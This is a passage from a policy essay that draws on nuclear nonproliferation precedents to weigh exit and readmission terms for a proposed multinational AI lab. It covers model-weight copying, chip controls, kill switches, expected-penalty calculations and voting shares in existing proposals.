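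Saudi Arabia may become the clearest test of whether a valuable country can expect leniency. Miller wrote in 2024 that an Iranian bomb would probably push Saudi Arabia to consider one too, and that the great powers might be reluctant to pressure a country they were competing to win over. The United States also has limited power to set strict conditions on nuclear sales when Russia and China are willing to supply the technology. Saudi Arabia's security has worsened since 2024. CNAS reported that a 2026 attack on the country's East-West pipeline disrupted an oil route that bypasses the Strait of Hormuz. If Saudi leaders started a weapons programme, they could reasonably expect their oil and their position in the region to shorten any punishment, even if they had never considered India's case.

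### Whether any leader has counted on acceptance

The most convincing evidence would be a record showing that a leader, before deciding to build weapons, used the treatment of India or Pakistan to estimate how long the penalties would last. A government's preparations could also show how long it expected to be isolated, since it might stockpile fuel and foreign currency for a few years of isolation but would need its own industries if it expected isolation to be permanent.

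Researchers also cannot check whether nuclear programmes started after 2008 were concentrated in countries important enough to hope to be treated as India was, because none are known.

No record of the first kind seems to have become public, although governments can keep such papers secret for decades. Rouhani's 2004 speech comes closest, but it was about a fuel cycle and came before the India deal. The Iranians who later hoped to be treated like India were unnamed and spoke in private, and the North Korean diplomat who cited India did so after his country had already conducted a nuclear test.

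Perkovich did find one change in conduct after the India deal. At least one state with plans for an advanced nuclear programme put off accepting the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. According to an official who spoke to him in May 2009, its leaders were dismayed that the United States was rewarding a country that had refused to join the NPT. He does not name the state, and the account rests on that one conversation. The leaders seem to have acted out of resentment rather than because they expected to be forgiven for building a bomb, but the delay still made it harder for inspectors to detect one.

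## Exit and readmission terms for a joint AI lab

India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test for its waiver, and its bombs were still useful by then. A government that left a joint AI lab would be on a much shorter timetable, because a copied model works immediately but may be out of date within a year. The lab's rules on leaving and readmission would have to take effect faster than the nuclear ones did and cover things that a departing government cannot give back.

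### What a leaver could take

The lab's most valuable product would be its model weights. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that anyone can copy a model without cost and that one country's use of it does not limit another's. Nuclear material, by contrast, is scarce, takes large plants to produce and leaves traces that inspectors can find. France proposed requiring states that leave the NPT to return what others had supplied. Such a duty makes sense for a reactor, but a state can return one copy of a model and keep another.

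The closest nuclear parallel to a model's weights is the bomb design that the Soviet Union promised China. China would still have needed a plant like Lanzhou to produce the uranium, whereas a state with a copied model needs only enough chips to run it.

Weights lose their value much faster than a reactor does, though. India's CIRUS reactor ran for 50 years and could keep producing plutonium, while a copied model falls behind as the lab trains better ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that some openly released models trail the best closed ones by only three months in certain capabilities. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts China about seven months behind the United States. Unless the departing country could improve the model on its own, it would probably lose its advantage over other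 countries within a year.

Methods stay useful longer than any one model because a member that leaves can use them to train the next one. They are also hard to trace. According to Abecassis and colleagues, AI developers rely mostly on trade secrets and avoid patents, so no public register would show what the lab owned. The nuclear comparison holds well here because Chinese engineers kept what they had learned at Lanzhou after the Soviet experts went home, and nobody could have taken that knowledge back.

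China's nuclear programme needed thousands of trained people, but frontier AI depends on far fewer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, probably a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced work. A government that called home 50 of those critical researchers could seriously damage the lab. But researchers may refuse to go, and the lab could offer them residence and good pay. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did something similar when it kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Staff will matter less if AI systems take over more of the research.

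Computing hardware is the closest match to nuclear plants because it is expensive, bulky and easy to count. Its supply is even more concentrated than that of nuclear goods. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). A member that left would need new chips to stay near the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from about $3 billion in 2025.

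However, cutting off chips works slowly, because a member that leaves can keep running the chips it already has for years, whereas a reactor stops when its fuel runs out. The lab would also depend on the governments that control the chip supply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that states, not the IAEA, apply nuclear export controls, so a body governing AI would need supplier states to act together. France's fuel sales to India after American shipments ended show how easily such cooperation can fail.

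Members would also differ greatly in how much a cut-off could hurt them. In late 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The lab that Abecassis and colleagues propose would unite middle-sized AI countries without the United States or China, but it would still run on American chips, so it would need Washington's help to cut off a leaver's chip supply.

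### When the gain comes before any forgiveness

The earlier example of expected penalties left out when a leaver's gain arrives. In that example, a penalty of 10 a year added up to 200 for a patient government if it never ended, and to 127 if there was a 3 percent chance each year that acceptance would end it.

Suppose that leaving brings a gain of 200. If the gain takes ten years to arrive, roughly as long as China needed to build a bomb, the patient government values it at about 120 today and stays, whether it hopes for acceptance or expects an endless penalty. If the gain arrives after one year, it is worth 190 today, or about 180 after two years, and the government leaves if it hopes for acceptance but still stays if it expects the penalty to be endless.

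Speed makes a bigger difference to a short-sighted government. A gain of 200 is worth 160 to it if it comes after one year, 128 after two and about 21 after ten. Its expected penalty is never more than 50. Such a government might therefore leave an AI lab, whatever the rules on readmission, even if it would not have started a bomb programme.

The gain could also protect the leaver from later penalties. A very capable model might let it make for itself what others refuse to sell, or make other countries unwilling to do without its products. If this happens after *T* years, the leaver expects to suffer the penalty only until then:

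expected penalty = *c* × (1 − (*d*(1 − *h*))^*T*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*))

As before, *c* is the yearly penalty, *d* is the discount factor and *h* is the yearly chance of acceptance. The table shows the results for a patient government.

| Years until the gain protects the leaver | Expected penalty, no acceptance | Expected penalty, 3 percent yearly chance of acceptance | Share of the penalty that acceptance removes |
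|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.5 | 19.2 | 1 percent |
| 5 | 45.2 | 42.7 | 6 percent |
| 10 | 80.3 | 71.1 | 11 percent |
| Never | 200 | 127 | 36 percent |

If the gain protects the leaver from the penalty within two years, later acceptance hardly matters and a promise never to forgive adds almost nothing, because the penalty stops hurting before anyone is likely to lift it. To deter a gain worth 190, the other members would have to impose a penalty of about 97 in each of the two years, compared with 9.5 a year if the penalty hurt forever. If they took a year to agree on a response, they would lose more than half of the penalty.

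*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes devices built into AI chips to enforce agreed rules on their use, also concludes that detection must be fast. In its simple model, an international agreement is stable if members detect a defection soon enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the AI race to 75 percent or less. This holds if members also believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and do not value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

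By a rough calculation, these numbers make defecting worth about as much as staying in the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 1, victory 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe 0. Defecting is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. If faster detection cut the chance of winning from 75 to 50 percent, defecting would be worth only 0.68.

The result changes if the leaver's advantage fades. Suppose a copied model is worth 80 in the first year and its value halves every year after that. The patient government values the total gain at about 152, so an endless penalty of 200 would keep it in the lab, but a penalty of 127 would not. A government that leaves can also expect to end up with an outdated model and good reasons to return, so the terms of readmission matter a great deal.

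The short lags between leading and following models suggest that most advantages have faded so far. But Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems that automate AI research could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. A member that left with a copy of such a system could use it to build the next model, and a small lead might grow. The lab would need penalties that start as soon as a member leaves, in case its lead grows, and readmission terms in case it falls behind.

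### Exit rules in the existing proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the most detailed exit terms, though for an agreement to halt work towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) rather than for a joint lab. The United States and China would lead the coalition. A member could leave under the NPT's "extraordinary events" wording, but would have to give 12 months' notice instead of the NPT's three.

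During those 12 months the departing member would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If credible evidence later showed that the former member was working towards superintelligence, others could take "protective actions" against it. They would normally try sanctions first, but could go on to sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The actions would have to stop once the coalition had verified that the threat was gone.

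The draft cites the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for penalizing a state after it has withdrawn, but its commentary concedes that they did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. Requiring a state to surrender its chips before leaving would close a gap that North Korea exploited, but a state that wants to leave and race ahead has little reason to cooperate. In that case, the notice period would mainly give everyone else a year's warning.

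Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or members could put important data centres in third countries. A kill switch works immediately, which suits a technology that can produce gains quickly. But it would let one government cripple another's computers during an unrelated dispute, so leaders may be reluctant to accept it.

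Finke also assumes an agreement to limit AI, and recommends only four months' notice. He has in mind a member with good reason to leave because a country outside the agreement has obtained chips and started building a frontier data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the members behind. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause. He does not discuss how the other members should respond to a withdrawal they consider illegitimate.

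Neither notice period would suit a joint lab without changes, because a member could spend the time copying whatever it did not already have. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, a member could leave on three months' notice, but it lost its votes as soon as the notice arrived and still owed its share of spending already authorized. An AI lab could similarly end a departing member's access to new models on the day notice arrives, though a careful member would then copy what it wanted before giving notice.

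*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organization Forethought, proposes a lab modeled on Intelsat. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight together 15 percent. Countries in "good standing" would share 10 percent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Governments would vote in proportion to their shares, but companies would have no votes.

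The lab would encrypt its weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would take at least two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same proposal, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. This method hides a secret number in a curve and gives each participant one point on it. If the curve were a straight line, two points would determine it, but one would reveal almost nothing about which line it is. With a curve that takes six points to determine, any six of the nine founders could recover the secret, but five could not.

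A founder that left would then take one useless piece. But the lab has to unlock the weights to run the model, and half of its computers would be in the United States. A host government might be able to copy the weights while they were in use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government help, but in a joint lab, one of the governments providing that help could steal the weights itself.

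Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal or readmission, even though the Intelsat agreement has a long one. The draft's main penalty is the loss of all AI-related trade, which applies to countries outside the lab that are not in good standing. Finding that a country is not in good standing takes two-thirds of the votes. With 52 percent, the United States could not make that finding alone, but it could block any finding against a partner it wanted to protect, or against itself if it left and kept its votes.

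The definition of good standing has another gap. A non-member qualifies if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above a set size without permission and has not attacked members. A member that left with a finished model and only ran it would seem to meet both conditions, even though the lab would still own the model.

Readmission would also be easy under this draft. Any applicant willing to invest and follow the rules could join unless two-thirds of the votes went against it, so a former member could return by paying the ordinary price for its shares. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, one opponent has been enough to keep India out.

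Goldstein and Salib propose a lab owned only by the United States and China, and their proposal also has no exit rule. Each country would get its own version of every model and roughly half of the computing power for running them. A country that left could keep all of this and would mainly lose access to the lab's future models. The equal split is meant to remove the temptation to leave, since neither country would be behind. But if one did leave, the other would have no third member to help it enforce a penalty.

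The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues has no exit rule either. It leaves open whether members would receive the models or only use them through a central operator. A departing member would have much less to take if it had only used them through the operator. A published summary of Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy's *A Joint International AI Lab* (2025), from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, describes plans for governance, security against leaks and responses to global threats, but mentions no terms for leaving.

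These omissions are understandable in early proposals, whose main purpose is to persuade governments to join, but they are risky. If the treaty doesn't set terms for exit and readmission, members will settle them after a member has left, when they have the strongest reasons to be lenient.

### Four ways to handle a leaver's return

The lab could copy the NPT, which recognized China under a cutoff date, and accept every state that had its own frontier model by a fixed date. The rule would strongly deter members from leaving after that date, because no latecomer could qualify. But it would encourage them to leave before it, a greater danger than in the 1960s because a member with access to the weights might copy them in a day. The lab would therefore have to choose a date that had already passed, such as the day it opened.

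A cut-off date also does little to improve a leaver's conduct. States that qualify gain nothing more by behaving well. The NPT, for example, has not limited China's arsenal. States that miss the date may hope for a new one when governments next renegotiate the treaty. That hope would be reasonable under Forethought's draft, which would require members to replace it with a permanent arrangement within five years of developing human-level AI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

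The lab could instead decide each case as it arose, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when it granted India a waiver. The prospect of a waiver weakens deterrence most for countries whose cooperation the other members expect to need again. AI could make this worse, because a country that left successfully might have a model that other members wanted to use. It would have the most to offer while its copy was new, so it would press for a deal within months. But the hope of a waiver might also keep it from selling or publishing the weights in the meantime.

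The main weakness of a waiver is that the members would negotiate its terms after deterrence had failed, and might ask for as little in return as the suppliers asked of India. The Paris climate agreement illustrates the risk of letting a member return without concessions. Finke recounts that the United States left, soon rejoined, and began to withdraw again four years later.

A permanent ban would avoid that problem if members kept to it. The closest precedent is the UN sanctions on North Korea. On paper a ban deters more than a waiver, but members thinking of leaving have seen those sanctions enforced less strictly over time. Members that wanted to trade with the leaver would be tempted to accept it in practice without asking for anything in return.

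A permanent ban could also encourage a leaver to sell or publish the weights, since it would have no chance of readmission to lose. This threat is riskier for AI than it was for nuclear technology, because anyone with enough chips could use published weights and no government could recall them, whereas A. Q. Khan's customers needed centrifuges and people who could run them.

The fourth option is to set the conditions for readmission in the founding treaty and require a large majority to relax them. The NPT has had similar conditions for entry since 1970. A state outside it can join at any time if it gives up its weapons and accepts full-scope safeguards. South Africa met these conditions in 1991, but India got much of the benefit of membership in 2008 without meeting them in full.

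Readmission terms as severe as the rest of the penalty would still deter states from leaving and give a state that left a reason to behave well, particularly if the treaty set harsher terms for a state that had sold or shared the weights.

The lab could not reasonably make deletion of the weights the main condition for readmission, because no inspector can prove that a government has destroyed its last copy of a file. South Africa's disarmament was easier to check because inspectors could compare the remaining nuclear material with production records. The lab would have to rely on conditions it could verify, such as requiring a returning member to put all its large chip clusters under inspection, pay missed contributions, and lend the lab some of its computing power for several years without receiving new models. The other members would benefit from the loan, so they would have less reason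 to end it early.

The treaty should set this loan as a share of the leaver's chips, because a dollar amount would soon be out of date. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

The share of votes needed to lower the price also matters. Under Forethought's shares, a two-thirds rule would let the United States grant a discount with fewer than 15 percent of the votes from other countries, while a 90 percent rule would let the eight smaller founders together block one. Raising the price should require the same vote as lowering it, since a leaver that feared a later increase would have little reason to start paying.

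A fixed price seems the best of the four options, but it has serious weaknesses. Nobody can calculate in advance what escaping the penalty will be worth, and a member could decide that a very valuable model justifies paying any price. Other members could also undercut the price by trading with the leaver separately. The treaty could forbid separate sales of chips and models, but each government would still have to keep that promise when doing so meant losing money.

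### A large and a small member leave

Suppose two members of the same lab consider leaving with a full copy of its latest model. The small member has 5 percent of the lab's chips on its territory and the large one has 50 percent. The whole lab needs six months to train its next model, and training time is inversely proportional to computing power.

The same rules apply to a large member and a small one. A member that leaves loses its votes and its access to new models on the day it gives notice, then incurs a penalty of 10 a year until it is readmitted. Both governments give future losses nearly as much weight as immediate ones. With a fixed readmission price, the expected penalty and the price total 200 for either member. With case-by-case waivers, the large member has a 10 percent chance each year of being readmitted for free, while the small one has a 1 percent chance because the others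 need it less.

Leaving is worth 20 every year to the large member, which can keep its model up to date. The small member cannot, so leaving is worth 20 to it in the first year and half as much in each later year.

| | Small member | Large member |
|---|---|---|
| Time it needs to train the next model alone | 10 years | 12 months |
| Time the remaining members need | 6.3 months | 12 months |
| Total value of leaving | 38 | 400 |
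| Expected cost with a fixed readmission price | 200 | 200 |
| Expected cost with case-by-case waivers | 168 | 69 |

The small member stays under both systems because its copy would soon be obsolete and its absence would barely affect the lab. The large member leaves under both. Its departure doubles the time the others need for their next model, so they would want it back quickly and would be more likely to grant a generous waiver.

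Readmission terms affect the large member's decision only if the lab can reduce what that member gains by leaving. Suppose the other members can disable the lab's chips on its territory, so that it has to build new data centres. If this cuts the value of leaving from 20 a year to 8, the total value falls to 160. The large member then stays if the readmission price is fixed at 200 in total, but leaves if it can hope for a waiver. If the others enforce only half of the yearly penalty and charge half the price, the cost of leaving falls to 100, which is less than 160, so the member still leaves.

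Getting a large member to accept such controls would be difficult. Forethought doubts that the United States would agree to let other founders hold kill switches. It suggests that each founder could own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share. The United States would find this easier to accept, but its chips would still work if it left.

A vote on a discount would also favour the large member. Suppose that member is the United States in Forethought's draft, and governments hold and vote all the shares. Once the United States had left and lost its 52 percent, the later members and the countries in good standing would hold 33 of the remaining 48 percentage points, slightly more than two-thirds. To regain access to American chips and customers, they could lower the readmission price even if all eight remaining founders objected. Forethought's outline would prevent this by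 also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty text omits that condition.

If one of the eight smaller founders left, the United States would still hold more than half of the votes, so it could refuse a discount by itself. The country that left would then have to pay the full price or make itself useful to Washington.
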